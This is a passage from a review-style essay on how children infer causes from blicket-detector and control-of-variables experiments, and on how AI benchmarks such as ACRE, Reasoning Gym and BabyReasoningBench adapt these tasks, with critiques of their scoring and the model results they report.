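Children do worse with three-part systems. In *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* (2016), children could work out a causal chain (A sets off B, which sets off C) from their own tests only from the age of 6 or 7. In *Children's causal interventions combine discrimination and confirmation* (2018), 39 children aged 5 to 7 could test each three-part system once to decide between two possible structures. Their choices fitted a mixture of maximising expected information gain and positive testing, which means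 doing whatever should produce an effect if a favoured explanation is right. For instance, a child who thinks one light sets off the other two will switch on that light, even if the other explanation predicts the same result.

In *Explaining for the Best Intervention*, adults given the same kind of light-bulb game mostly chose the most informative test and usually identified the right structure after seeing an informative result. Children aged 5 to 7 relied mostly on positive tests, and they identified the structure no better than chance even after an informative test. Children asked to explain or report their choices drew the right conclusion more often than chance, but explaining did not change which tests they chose. Choosing a good test and drawing the right conclusion from it are therefore partly separate skills. Lapidow and Walker note that children also struggle with three-part systems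 when an experimenter does the testing, so some of the difficulty must come from the problem itself.

### Controlled experiments at school age

Scientists usually avoid confounding by using the control-of-variables strategy, which means changing one factor at a time. Chen and Klahr (1999), in *All Other Things Being Equal*, studied how 87 children aged 7 to 10 learn it. The children worked with springs, ramps and objects sinking in water. Each apparatus had four factors with two settings each. To test whether a ramp's surface matters, for example, a child had to set up two ramps with different surfaces but the same slope, starting point and kind of ball.

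Before any teaching, second graders (average age 7 years 10 months) set up a controlled comparison 26% of the time, third graders 34% and fourth graders 48%. All three rates are well above the 8% that a child would get by varying the right factor and choosing everything else at random. Most comparisons were still confounded, and a typical mistake was to change the factor in question together with one or more others.

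Chen and Klahr divided the children into three groups. The first group received direct instruction, in which the experimenter showed good and bad comparisons and explained what was wrong with the bad ones. These children also answered questions about each of their own comparisons, such as whether they could "tell for sure" from the result. The second group answered the questions but had no instruction, and the third had neither. In the group with instruction, the share of comparisons that were controlled rose from 34% to 65%, and stayed above 60% about a week later on the two apparatuses they had not yet used. The other groups did not reliably improve. Instruction also helped the children learn more about the springs, ramps and sinking objects, presumably because controlled comparisons gave them clearer results.

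After the lesson, third graders applied the strategy to apparatus they had not trained on, but second graders did not. The second graders did somewhat better on the apparatus they had trained on, though not by a statistically reliable margin. Seven months later, teachers at one of the two schools gave participants and their classmates a written test with 15 comparisons about subjects such as growing plants and baking cookies. By then, all the participants at that school had received the instruction. Of those who had been in fourth grade, 79% judged at least 13 comparisons correctly, compared with 15% of classmates who had not taken part in the study. The difference among the younger children (40% against 22%) was not statistically reliable. Parents had volunteered the participants for the study, so the classmates were not a random control group.

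Changing one factor at a time is not always the best test, though. In Bramley, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Children's failure to control variables may reflect adaptive decision-making*, 104 children aged 7 to 13 tried to work out a box with six switches and some lights. The experimenter told half of them that only one switch worked, and the other half that only one was broken. Any working switch was enough to turn on the lights, and each test cost the child a token. The expected gain from the first test is easy to calculate:

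| First test | Only one switch works | Only one switch is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on one switch | 0.65 bits | 0.65 bits |
| Turn on three switches | 1 bit | 0 bits |

When only one switch works, turning on three at once rules out half of the candidates whether or not the lights come on. When only one is broken, the lights will come on regardless, so the test can't help identify it. Children adjusted modestly in the right direction. In their first test, 50% of those in the group with one working switch turned on several at once, compared with 29% in the group with one broken switch.

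Some experiments that look confounded may therefore be reasonable choices by children who expect few of the factors to matter. This doesn't justify all the mistakes with springs and ramps, where the experimenter had named one factor to test and changing others made the result unclear. But when an AI system chooses its own experiments, a scoring rule that counts every change of several objects at once as an error would penalise some of the most efficient choices.

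### Acting on confounding and explaining it

Many 4-year-olds separate two confounded beads, while most 8-year-olds' comparisons of springs and ramps are confounded. The tasks differ in more than the children's ages. The bead task involves two candidate causes and no prior knowledge, while the ramp task has four factors and children already have opinions about slopes and balls. Children at play can also try things until something works, whereas the children in Chen and Klahr's study had to plan a comparison in advance and, in two of the groups, justify it.

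In *Young children's metacognitive awareness of confounded evidence*, Köksal, Sodian and Legare (2021) showed 60 children aged 5 and 6 a box that lit up when certain cubes were on it. The experimenter put a target cube on the box with another cube, and the box lit up. She asked each child whether they knew if the target cube worked, and asked them to explain their answer. Children who claimed to know also had to say whether they really knew or were just guessing. She then either repeated the trial or put the target cube on alone, and asked again.

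| What the child could do | Share of the 60 children |
|---|---|
| Say they did not know enough, after seeing the pair twice | 53% |
| Say they did not know enough, after seeing the target cube work alone | 5% |
| Explain at least once that there were two possible causes | 40% |
| Suggest testing the target cube alone, after seeing the pair twice | 38% |

The researchers put the last question only to children who had said they did not know enough, and 23 of the 30 they asked gave the right test. The children's main difficulty was recognising that they didn't know, as 47% insisted they knew about the cube after seeing only the pair. These children may have been reasoning like the 4-year-olds in McCormack's study, who called nearly every object a blicket unless they had seen it fail.

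Köksal and colleagues note that about half of the children in the bead experiments isolated the beads, and about half of the children in their own study could say that the evidence was not enough. They suggest that a habit of treating any object present as a cause of the effect hinders children in both tasks. The children who could say so were older, however, averaging 5 years 10 months compared with about 4 and a half in the bead experiments. Slightly older children can plan their own tests if the problem is simple enough. In Sodian, Zaitchik and Carey (1991), *Young children's differentiation of hypothetical beliefs from evidence*, first and second graders devised ways to gather indirect evidence that would decide between two hypotheses.

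The gap between acting and explaining is therefore about a year on a simple toy, and several years when a child has to design a controlled experiment with many factors. Benchmark designers who want a human comparison have to match the task as well as the age. Answering multiple-choice questions about confounded evidence is closer to what Köksal's 5- and 6-year-olds did than to what 4-year-olds do with beads. A program that picks its own tests is closer to the children at play.

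## ACRE, an image benchmark built on the toy machine

About half of the children in Köksal's study said they didn't know enough to judge a cube, but most earlier blicket experiments didn't include that answer as an option. ACRE (Abstract Causal REasoning) includes it as one of three. Zhang and four co-authors published the benchmark in 2021 to test whether vision systems could do more than count how often an object and the light occur together. For each question, a system has to say whether the machine would be "activated", "inactivated" or "undetermined".

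### How a problem works

Each problem has six context images and four query images. The objects are cubes, spheres and cylinders in two materials and eight colours. In the context images, the objects sit on a pink machine that is either lit or dark. The first three images introduce the machine by showing one object that lights it alone, another that doesn't, and then both together. The other three show a new set of objects in various groups, and the machine lights up for one or two of those groups. The system is never given the word "blicket" and only predicts the state of the machine.

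Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, give a problem of the same kind in words. It has seven objects, which are easier to follow as letters:

| Trial | On the machine | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | On |
| 2 | B | Off |
| 3 | A, B | On |
| 4 | C, D, E, F, G | On |
| 5 | E, F, G | Off |
| 6 | C, D | On |

A works alone, so it is a blicket. B fails alone, so it isn't one, and neither are E, F and G, which fail as a group. At least one of C and D must be a blicket, but they have only been on the machine together, so nobody can tell which.

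A system cannot find the right answers just by counting how often the light came on with each object. The light came on in both trials with A and both trials with C, but the right answer is "activated" for A and "undetermined" for C.

Two of the four queries in an ACRE problem show a single object. The other two start from a context image in which the machine was dark and add some objects to it. In this problem, if a query added C to the group in trial 5, the answer would be "undetermined". If it added both C and D, the answer would be "activated". Zhang calls these interventional queries, although the system does not act on anything.

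Zhang sorts the queries into four types, three of them named after the inferences in the child experiments:

| Query type | What the context images show about a single object | Answer | Share of all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | It always works, or always fails, when tested | Activated or inactivated | 39.49% |
| Indirect | It has not worked alone, but it was in a group that worked and the rest of that group fails | Activated | 12.02% |
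| Screening-off | It fails alone, but was on the lit machine with a possible blicket | Inactivated | 21.71% |
| Backward blocking | Nobody has tested it alone, and another possible blicket was there each time the machine lit up | Undetermined | 26.78% |

The problems come in three splits of 10,000, each with 6,000 for training, 2,000 for tuning and 2,000 for testing. In the standard split, the training and test problems are of the same kind. The other two splits require the same reasoning but test whether a system can generalise. In the compositionality split, the test objects have combinations of shape, material and colour that never appear in training, so a system might train on red cubes and blue spheres and be tested on blue cubes. In the systematicity split, the machine lights up in three of the six context images during training and in four during testing.

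### The results in 2021

Zhang tested seven neural networks trained on the images and the correct answers. Three, including MXGNet, came from research on the visual pattern puzzles in IQ tests. Zhang also built three hybrids, in which a neural network turned the images into a table of which objects were present and whether the machine was lit, and a separate program computed the answers from the table. The program in NS-RW only counts. NS-PC uses a standard causal discovery algorithm that tests for statistical independence between variables, and NS-Opt searches for the causal graph that best reproduces the table.

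These are scores on the standard split, in per cent:

| System | All queries | All four queries in a problem | Direct | Indirect | Screening-off | Backward blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| MXGNet (neural) | 33.0 | 1.0 | 27.7 | 29.6 | 14.9 | 59.1 |
| CNN-BERT (best neural) | 43.6 | 3.5 | 52.2 | 44.5 | 42.6 | 32.2 |
| NS-RW (counting hybrid) | 46.6 | 6.5 | 88.9 | 99.3 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
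| NS-PC (hybrid) | 59.3 | 21.2 | 84.5 | 29.3 | 78.3 | 20.5 |
| NS-Opt (best hybrid) | 66.3 | 27.0 | 91.6 | 69.3 | 85.4 | 12.0 |

The neural networks of 2021 did little better than a program that always answers "activated", which would get 37.3% of queries right. NS-Opt did much better, but it answered all four queries correctly in only 27% of problems. About 70% of the queries it got wrong were backward blocking queries, for which the correct answer is "undetermined". A system that never answered "undetermined" could still score 73% by getting every other query right.

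Zhang suggests that NS-PC did worse than NS-Opt because six trials are too few for reliable tests of independence. Children manage with even fewer trials, but they don't have to discover the whole causal structure from statistics.

The neural networks scored about the same on new combinations of shape, material and colour as on the standard split, and Zhang takes this as a sign of some causal reasoning. This is weak evidence, because the score of a system that is nearly guessing can't fall much when the objects change. Most of the networks did worse when the number of lit images changed. CNN-BERT fell to 39.9% overall and got none of the screening-off queries right, though random guessing would have got a third of them right.

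### What the counting solver shows

NS-RW, one of the weaker systems in the table, is the most useful for judging the benchmark. It treats any object that has appeared on a lit machine as a likely cause. It gets nearly all the direct and indirect queries right and nearly all the others wrong, so counting is enough for the first two types but does not help with the other two. Zhang describes the result as a "sanity check". It serves the same purpose as the two-cause task in the 2001 screening-off study with children.

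This check is needed to interpret scores on screening-off queries. If NS-RW had scored 70% on them, another system's 75% would not be evidence of anything beyond counting. But NS-RW scored 46.6% overall, so an overall score well above that must come at least partly from queries that counting can't solve. According to *Supplementary Material for ACRE* by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, these queries make up about half of the total.

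NS-RW's results also help separate errors in perception from errors in reasoning. It scored 99.3% on indirect queries, which it could not have done if its neural network often misread the images. The hybrids share that network, so most of their mistakes are in reasoning. A low score for a purely neural system is harder to interpret, because the system may never have learned to pick out the objects.

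The result also settles a disagreement over what a screening-off query is. NS-RW's 7.2% fits Zhang's definition, in which the object is not a blicket and the machine stays dark. *Towards A Unified Neural Architecture for Visual Recognition and Reasoning* (2023) instead describes these queries as testing whether a system knows that any group with at least one blicket lights the machine. If that were so, "activated" would be a common answer, and NS-RW would often have been right.

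But counting is only the simplest shortcut. "RW" stands for the Rescorla-Wagner model of associative learning, in which objects share the credit for an outcome. Shared credit makes the model powerful, but NS-RW leaves it out. The full formula does better on the example problem. If a learner repeats the six trials many times with a small learning rate, the strengths settle at 1 for A, 0 for B, E, F and G, and 0.5 for C and D. A program that treated those values as "activated", "inactivated" and "undetermined" would get all seven objects right.

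The full model can wrongly rule out an object that might work. *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* (2025) gives an example in which a brown cube lights the lamp on its own, a yellow sphere doesn't, and the cube lights it together with a blue cylinder. Nobody can tell from this whether the cylinder works, but after many rounds the associative learner gives the cube a strength of 1 and the cylinder a strength of 0.

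The blue cylinder is a case of backward blocking in the psychologists' sense, because another object already explains the light. Objects C and D are just a confounded pair, since neither is tested alone. Zhang's definition covers both cases, and Zhang's released code uses the vaguer name "potential" queries for them. An associative learner could do well on the confounded pairs and badly on the true backward blocking queries, but the published results combine the two into one score, so they would not show the difference.

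### When a bias looks like a skill

By definition, a query is a backward blocking query when its answer is "undetermined", so backward blocking queries and "undetermined" answers make up the same share of the data, 26.78%. Zhang and colleagues also give both shares for each of the three splits, where they match at 26.65%, 26.75% and 26.94%.

Scores on backward blocking queries are therefore easy to misread, because a program that always answered "undetermined" would score 100% on them without looking at an image. MXGNet had the highest score of any 2021 system on these queries in the standard split, 59.1%, and Zhang describes it as learning best there. But its overall score was 33.0%, slightly below random guessing.

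A program that ignored the images could score nearly as well as MXGNet. Suppose it answered "undetermined" 59% of the time and split its other answers evenly between "activated" and "inactivated". It would get 59% of backward blocking queries right, about 20% of the rest, and 31% overall. MXGNet scored 59%, about 24% and 33%. It may have learned a little from the images, but a preference for answering "undetermined" could account for nearly all of its apparent strength.

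The same problem affects two other query types. For single objects, the answer to an indirect query is always "activated", and the answer to a screening-off query is always "inactivated". CNN-LSTM, another of the neural networks, scored 63.3% on screening-off queries in the systematicity split and 8.7% on backward blocking. It could have reached its screening-off score by answering "inactivated" more often than the other options.

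Overall accuracy gives some protection, since a system that always gave the same answer would be right at most about 37% of the time. A better safeguard would be to report how often a system answers "undetermined" when the images do determine the answer. A system that answers "undetermined" on 59% of the backward blocking queries can tell them apart from these other queries if its rate on the others is 5%, but not if it is 55%.

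### Solving ACRE by elimination

A person with a pencil can solve every ACRE problem in three steps:

1. Cross out every object that was ever on the machine while it was dark.
2. Look at each trial in which the machine lit up. If only one object in it is left, that object is a blicket.
3. Mark everything else as undetermined.

In the example, trials 2 and 5 eliminate B, E, F and G. Only A is then left in trial 1, so A is a blicket. C and D are left together in trials 4 and 6, so both are undetermined.

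The machine will light up for a queried group if the group contains a known blicket or all the objects left over from any one lit trial. It will stay dark if every object in the group has been crossed out. Otherwise the answer is "undetermined".

The method is exact as long as any one blicket always lights the machine and nothing else does. If an object is neither crossed out nor the only one left in any lit trial, it could be a blicket, since nothing rules it out. It could also not be one, since each lit trial has at least one other object left that could have lit the machine. "Undetermined" is therefore the right answer. The method uses no probabilities and needs no training.

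This is arguably deduction and has little to do with causes. The rule never changes across 30,000 problems, and a detective who knew which groups of guests had opened a door could use the same three steps to work out which guests have a key. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) states the task without causal terms: the light is on if the set of objects on the machine overlaps with the set of blickets.

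The interventional queries don't add much to ACRE. The difference between acting and watching matters when there might be a hidden common cause. ACRE has none, so the answer for a group of objects is the same whether somebody has just added one of them or the whole group was there from the start.

On the other hand, much of the reasoning in the child experiments is also elimination, even in the Bayesian account. A 4-year-old who concludes that B is a blicket because A failed is ruling out a cause, so the objection that ACRE is "only deduction" would apply to the child's reasoning too. Using evidence to rule out causes is part of causal inference, even if a logic puzzle can require the same steps.

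ACRE leaves out everything a child must work out before she can start eliminating objects: whether the machine follows an OR rule or an AND rule, whether it ever misfires, and how common blickets are. The 4-year-olds in the base-rate experiment took into account how common blickets were, but in ACRE, when the evidence leaves an object's status open, the answer is "undetermined" however common blickets are. A high score therefore shows that a system can apply one fixed rule and recognise when the evidence is insufficient, but not that it could have found the rule or would notice if the rule changed.

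### Later vision models

Researchers at DeepMind soon beat the 2021 results with a neural network called Aloe. Ding, Hill and colleagues (2020) described it in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* and later tested it on ACRE. Aloe first divides each image into separate objects, which it learns to do without labels. It then uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to compare every object in every image with all the others. The only task-specific feedback it gets is the correct answers.

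The table compares its scores with those of the best hybrid, again in per cent:

| Query type | Aloe, new combinations | NS-Opt, new combinations | Aloe, more lit images | NS-Opt, more lit images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.8 | 69.0 | 93.9 | 67.4 |
| Direct | 97.1 | 92.5 | 97.2 | 94.7 |
| Indirect | 90.8 | 76.1 | 71.2 | 88.4 |
| Screening-off | 96.8 | 88.3 | 99.0 | 82.8 |
| Backward blocking | 78.8 | 13.5 | 94.5 | 16.1 |

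Aloe outputs "undetermined" for most backward blocking queries but still gets nearly all the direct and screening-off queries right, so a preference for one answer can't explain its scores, although it could explain MXGNet's. Ding and colleagues reused the settings from an object-tracking task without tuning them for ACRE, and they report their first attempt. They conclude that the result dispels the idea that neural networks can only find correlations.

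Aloe's result is good evidence against the claim that neural networks can't do more than count on this task. It also suggests that Zhang's 2021 results reflect the limits of particular networks. Aloe used a transformer that learned to reason about separate objects. CNN-BERT also used a transformer, but on whole images, and the hybrids had separate objects but no network that learned how to reason about them.

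Aloe may not have learned the elimination rule, though. When the number of lit images changed, it did very well on backward blocking queries and much worse on indirect ones, where NS-Opt beat it by 17 points. On new combinations, it was weak on backward blocking instead. A system using elimination would do equally well on both types in both splits. Aloe seems more likely to have learned a boundary between "activated" and "undetermined" that shifts slightly with the training data. Ding and colleagues themselves warn that hidden biases could keep datasets like these from measuring what researchers intend.

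Aloe also learned from 24,000 answered queries in each split, far more practice than any child gets with a blicket detector.

With the newest vision-language models, which take pictures and text together, it is again hard to tell poor perception from poor reasoning. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) studies this problem using ACRE and two other visual benchmarks, and argues that perception is a bottleneck in such tests. NS-RW shows how to check for this on ACRE, because a system that fails even the queries that counting can solve may be misreading the images.

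### Text versions for language models

Replacing the images with text means that a model doesn't have to interpret pictures. Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, replaced each image with an English description in one version and a list of numbers in another. They offered the three possible answers and counted any other reply as wrong.

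GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, scored 27.2% on the English version and 51.2% on the numerical one. GPT-3.5 scored 18.4% and 44.5%. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step lowered its scores to 21.4% and 39.4%. The researchers suggest that the English descriptions contain distracting information or trigger biases that the numerical ones don't.

A model that understood nothing but always gave a valid answer would be right about a third of the time, so scores below 33.3% must also partly reflect invalid replies or a strong preference for the wrong answer. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, had the best score on the English version, at 37.1%. A program that always answers "activated" gets almost exactly the same score. GPT-2 scored zero on the numerical version.

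Gendron and colleagues also found that the GPT models favoured backward blocking cases on the English version when they reasoned step by step. In ACRE, this means favouring the answer "undetermined", so the models could score well on backward blocking queries without recognising confounded evidence.

Qiu and colleagues got much better results from GPT-4 a few months later, using similar English descriptions. On 100 ACRE problems, the June 2023 version of the model answered 64.0% of queries correctly and got all four queries right in 28% of problems. Replacing the objects with numbers made little difference. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4, and their prompts and samples of problems differed. The 37-point gap shows how much such details can matter, so the 27.2% is poor evidence of what GPT-4 could do.

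In the main experiment, the model read the six trials and labelled each object "on", "off" or "undetermined". An ordinary computer program then used those labels to answer the queries. The program also checked the labels against the six trials and sent any mismatches back to the model, which could try again up to twice and propose five sets of labels each time.

| Model (2023) | Answering directly: queries | Answering directly: whole problems | Labels plus program: queries | Labels plus program: whole problems |
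|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64.0% | 28% | 82.5% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.2% | 12% | 71.5% | 44% |
| Claude 2 | 51.7% | 6% | 79.2% | 55% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 51.7% | 10% | 64.5% | 29% |

Most of GPT-4's improvement came from the first step. With a single set of labels and no second try, it reached 78.2%. When GPT-4 applied its own final labels in place of the program, it got 77.8% of queries and 47% of whole problems right. Asking it to think step by step as it applied them cut the share of whole problems it solved to 25%. So these models could often work out which objects mattered, but then made mistakes when applying what they had worked out. Claude 2 is the clearest example. It solved 6 of the 100 problems when answering directly, but its labels were good enough for the program to solve 55.

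The labels can't express everything the trials show, which may have lowered the scores. In the example problem, C and D are each undetermined, but together they will certainly light the machine. If the program returns "undetermined" for a group of undetermined objects, it will treat the correct labels as a mistake on trial 6 and lead the model towards incorrect ones.

Every model in the table dates from 2023, and today's models are far stronger, so the scores are out of date. The gap between accuracy on single queries and accuracy on whole problems is still worth reporting for newer models. Qiu and colleagues point out that when a model gets many queries right but few whole problems, some of its correct answers may not come from the rule.

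### ACRE as a training exercise

*Reasoning Gym*, the library that supplied the example problem, adapts the ACRE test for training language models. Stojanovski and colleagues built it for reinforcement learning. A program checks a model's answers, and training rewards the correct ones. The library can generate unlimited new problems across more than 100 tasks.

The ACRE prompt gives more guidance than the original benchmark did. It states that some objects have a hidden power to activate the detector, and it instructs the model to answer "undetermined" when there is not enough evidence. The vision systems of 2021 had to learn both points from examples.

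ACRE lacks the difficulty settings that most tasks in the library have, such as longer words or larger grids, so its "easy" and "hard" evaluations use the same kind of problem. A researcher who wanted a harder version would have to write one, perhaps with more candidates, a machine that sometimes fails, or an AND rule under which the elimination method doesn't work.

Stojanovski and colleagues report that o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained for reasoning, averaged 63.5% on the hard settings across the library, compared with 40.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model. Those averages cover tasks as varied as algebra and Rubik's cubes, so they don't show how either model scored on ACRE.

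Anyone who tests a newer model on ACRE now needs to know whether it was trained on these exercises. If it was, a high score shows that it learned this task, with this rule and these three answers. Stojanovski and colleagues' training experiments cover areas such as algebra, logic and games, but not the induction category that contains ACRE, so they don't show whether training on blicket problems helps a model with any other causal question.

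## Written versions of the child tests for language models

ACRE borrows the logic of the child experiments but uses software-generated problems. Other researchers have stayed closer to the original experiments by describing the toy and the trials in words and asking a language model the experimenter's questions. This allows a comparison with published results for children, but it changes the task. Some of these tests also have very few questions.

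### LaMDA in 2023

In *Comparing Machines and Children*, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) tested LaMDA, a Google language model built for conversation, on twelve experiments, nearly all from child psychology. Three were about causes, one involving gears and two involving blicket detectors. The researchers ran each task ten times and compared the answers with published findings about children instead of testing children themselves.

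In pilot work, LaMDA cited published papers in its answers. The word "blicket" is new to children, but by 2023 it was common in language models' training text. The researchers therefore renamed blickets "Zerpdas" and changed other names, objects and colours.

Two of the researchers and two independent coders rated the answers on a six-point scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Failed a control question, made something up or gave an irrelevant answer |
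| 1 | Human-like, but less than 25% correct |
| 2 | 25–49% correct |
| 3 | 50–74% correct |
| 4 | 75–99% correct, slightly unclear |
| 5 | Completely correct, as good as a child |

LaMDA averaged 4.33 on social and moral questions, 2.91 on perception and 2.86 on theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people believe. It did worst on causal reasoning, with an average of 1.34:

| Causal task | Condition | Average score |
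|---|---|---|
| Gears | One gear pushes the other | 3.42 |
| Gears | Each gear pushes the other | 2.02 |
| Blicket detector (Gopnik and Sobel) | Categorisation | 0.98 |
| Blicket detector (Gopnik and Sobel) | Induction | 1.06 |
| Blicket detector (Lucas) | AND rule, hypothesis given | 0.76 |
| Blicket detector (Lucas) | OR rule, hypothesis given | 0.92 |
| Blicket detector (Lucas) | AND rule, no hypothesis given | 1.12 |
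| Blicket detector (Lucas) | OR rule, no hypothesis given | 0.44 |

The 1.34 is the mean of these eight scores, and the gears pull it up. The six blicket conditions average only 0.88.

These scores are too low to show much about causal reasoning. If the questions were all yes-or-no, random guessing would get about half right and usually score 2 or 3. An average below 1 is possible only if some runs scored 0, so LaMDA must sometimes have failed a control question or given an answer unrelated to the task. In one reply it identified the Zerpda as a bright blue wig, and it often answered with strange internet links. In replies like these, LaMDA had not started the task, so they don't show a failure of causal inference.

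The gear questions are more informative, since LaMDA did fairly well on the simpler one. Kosoy and colleagues suggest that it relied on the kinds of causal relationship most common in text, whereas children in the original study accepted unusual relationships as readily as common ones. This is plausible, but two gears that push each other are also harder to describe in words. The blicket scores don't show the same preference, since LaMDA scored higher on the unusual AND rule than on the OR rule when it was given no hypothesis.

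The researchers point out that LaMDA, unlike GPT-4, was not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. They worry that such training removes obvious mistakes without changing what the model understands. But Google had fine-tuned LaMDA in other ways, so its answers don't reflect only what a model learns from predicting text. LaMDA is also a poor guide to how the best chatbots of 2023 would perform, and an even poorer guide to those of 2026.

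### Imitation and innovation

In May 2023, five months before Qiu's team published its GPT-4 results on ACRE, two members of the LaMDA team and Eunice Yiu made a broader argument about what such failures mean.

*Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) distinguishes imitation, which passes on what other people already know, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with the world. Because language models learn from text that people have written, the paper compares them to writing, print and libraries, which also spread existing knowledge. On this view, a model's successes show what can be learned by imitation, and its failures suggest which abilities may require more than that.

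In a study of tools, researchers asked children, adults and five language models of the time what could help someone hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. A plant pot would work, although it looks nothing like a sleeve. A coffee lid is associated with the sleeve but wouldn't help. Children aged 3 to 7 chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 96%. The models were almost as good as people at saying which objects go together, but much worse at choosing the useful one.

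Four-year-olds freely explored a virtual blicket detector and worked out which blocks were blickets. Researchers then described the children's trials in words to GPT, PaLM and LaMDA and asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models did poorly, and some cited the researchers' own blicket papers as the source of their answers.

This evidence supports only part of the argument. The models received the trials that the children had produced, so a lack of exploration can't explain why the models failed to draw the right conclusions. A failure also shows only that one particular model hasn't learned an ability from text, whereas a success would show that a model can. Yiu and colleagues acknowledged this limit by putting "(yet)" in their title, but the Association for Psychological Science left it out of its headline, *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation,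 but Not Innovation*.

The claim about blickets no longer holds for later models. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored 100% on the standard AND and OR tasks. The model chose its own tests and had to name both the rule and the exact set of blickets. Software assigned the blickets at random, so the model could not have found the answers in its training text.

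The model may still have learned from text how to investigate a blicket detector. But people can use a method learned from others to discover new facts, as children did after Chen and Klahr taught them to run controlled comparisons. This makes imitation and innovation harder to separate than the 2023 argument implies.

### BabyReasoningBench

The newest written test, *BABYREASONINGBENCH* (Dhole, 2026), is for much weaker models. Dhole tested two small language models trained on 10 million and 100 million words, including transcripts of adults talking to children. Researchers build such models partly to see what a learner could pick up from roughly the kind of language children hear.

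The benchmark has 19 tasks, each based on a classic child experiment. Dhole gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, a short description of each task and had it write one multiple-choice question for each. He checked these seed questions, had GPT-5.2 write ten variants of each, then reviewed them all and made small edits. This produced 209 questions, 11 per task.

Four of the tasks concern causal inference or confounding. The percentages sound more precise than they are, so the table also gives the number of correct answers and a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample:

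| Task | 10 million words | 95% interval | 100 million words | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blicket inference | 7 of 11 (63.6%) | 35–85% | 8 of 11 (72.7%) | 43–90% |
| Causal structure | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 52–95% | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | 5–48% |
| Exploratory play | 6 of 11 (54.5%) | 28–79% | 4 of 11 (36.4%) | 15–65% |
| Control of variables | 5 of 11 (45.5%) | 21–72% | 3 of 11 (27.3%) | 10–57% |

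Dhole lists blicket inference among the tasks that improve with more training text, but the model with more training text got only one more blicket question right. Across all four tasks, it got 17 of 44 questions right, while the other model got 27.

Most of that gap comes from causal structure, where the score fell from 9 to 2. A sign test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, gives a p-value between about 0.02 and 0.07, depending on which questions each model got right. With 19 tasks to compare, one chance difference of this size would not be surprising.

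Even these calculations are too generous, because they treat the questions as independent. Ten of the 11 are variants of the first, so a model that is drawn to a certain phrase in one may be drawn to it in the others. If the correlation between answers to any two variants is r, then 11 questions carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number = 11 / (1 + 10r)

If the correlation is 0.1, the 11 questions provide as much information as 5.5 independent ones, and if it is 0.3, they provide as much as fewer than 3. The actual correlation is unknown, but it seems high enough to matter, because the model trained on less text got all 11 questions right on one task and all 11 wrong on another. New seed questions would therefore add more information than further variants.

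#### What guessing would score

The paper does not state how many answer options the questions have, which makes the scores hard to interpret. These are the chances of doing as well as the two models did on the blicket questions by guessing, again treating the questions as independent:

| Options per question | Average score from guessing | Chance of 7 or more right | Chance of 8 or more right |
|---|---|---|---|
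| Two | 50% | 27% | 11% |
| Three | 33% | 4% | 0.9% |
| Four | 25% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

With four options, both models did better on the blicket questions than guessing would easily explain. With two, neither score is remarkable.

The same uncertainty affects the whole benchmark. The models got 109 and 112 of the 209 questions right (52.2% and 53.6%), which Dhole calls "moderate to strong" performance. If every question had two options, random guessing would get 104 or 105 right on average, and both models' totals would be within about one standard deviation of that.

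#### How the models choose an answer

The small models do not write out an answer. Dhole instead calculates how likely each model considers the words of each option to be, given the question, and counts the likeliest option as its choice. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the score of an option is a sum over its tokens:

score = Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens)

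Scoring an option by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens favours short options. A probability is never more than 1, so its logarithm is never above zero, and an extra token can never raise the score. Suppose one option has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.2, and another has eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. Using natural logarithms, the first scores 3 × −1.61 = −4.8 and the second scores 8 × −0.69 = −5.5. The first option wins, although the model assigns a higher probability to every token in the second. Dividing each score by the number of tokens would reverse the result.

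This could matter a lot for questions about confounding, where an answer like "you can't tell, because both levers moved together" is much longer than "the left lever." Dhole tried to keep the options similar in length but did not strictly require it. A simple check would be to score the options again without the question. If the same options still scored highest, the models' choices would have little to do with the evidence in the question.

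#### Revised scores and how others cite them

The March 2026 version of the paper reports scores from a rerun, but parts of the text still seem to describe the earlier scores. The results section says that class inclusion, a task about whether there are more dogs or more animals, is "no longer at floor" (no longer close to zero), but the conclusion still refers to "sharp failures" on it. The abstract describes overall performance as low, which also doesn't fit "moderate to strong". Dhole does not explain what changed between the runs, so the new scores may depend on details of the procedure as well as on the models.

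Dhole reports that the model with less training text did as well or better on many tasks. Alderete and colleagues simplify this result when they cite the benchmark as finding that smaller language models improve with scale. Dhole also notes that the blicket questions don't test whether a model can tell an AND rule from an OR rule.

Dhole considers written versions of most of these tasks trivial for leading models, but he reports no scores for those models. The benchmark could still be useful for studying small models, though the current results do not show whether either of the two tested can reason about causes.

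### From play to multiple choice

The exploratory play task is based on Schulz and Bonawitz's two-lever toy. In the original experiment, groups of children saw different trials, and the evidence came from comparing how long each group then played with the toy. The experimenters didn't ask the children any questions, so no child could give a wrong answer.

A multiple-choice version of this task needs one correct answer. It might describe the two levers and ask what a child should do next, with "press one lever at a time" among the options. That tests whether a model can recognise a good experiment in a list, whereas the children had to become interested in the toy and think of something to try on their own.

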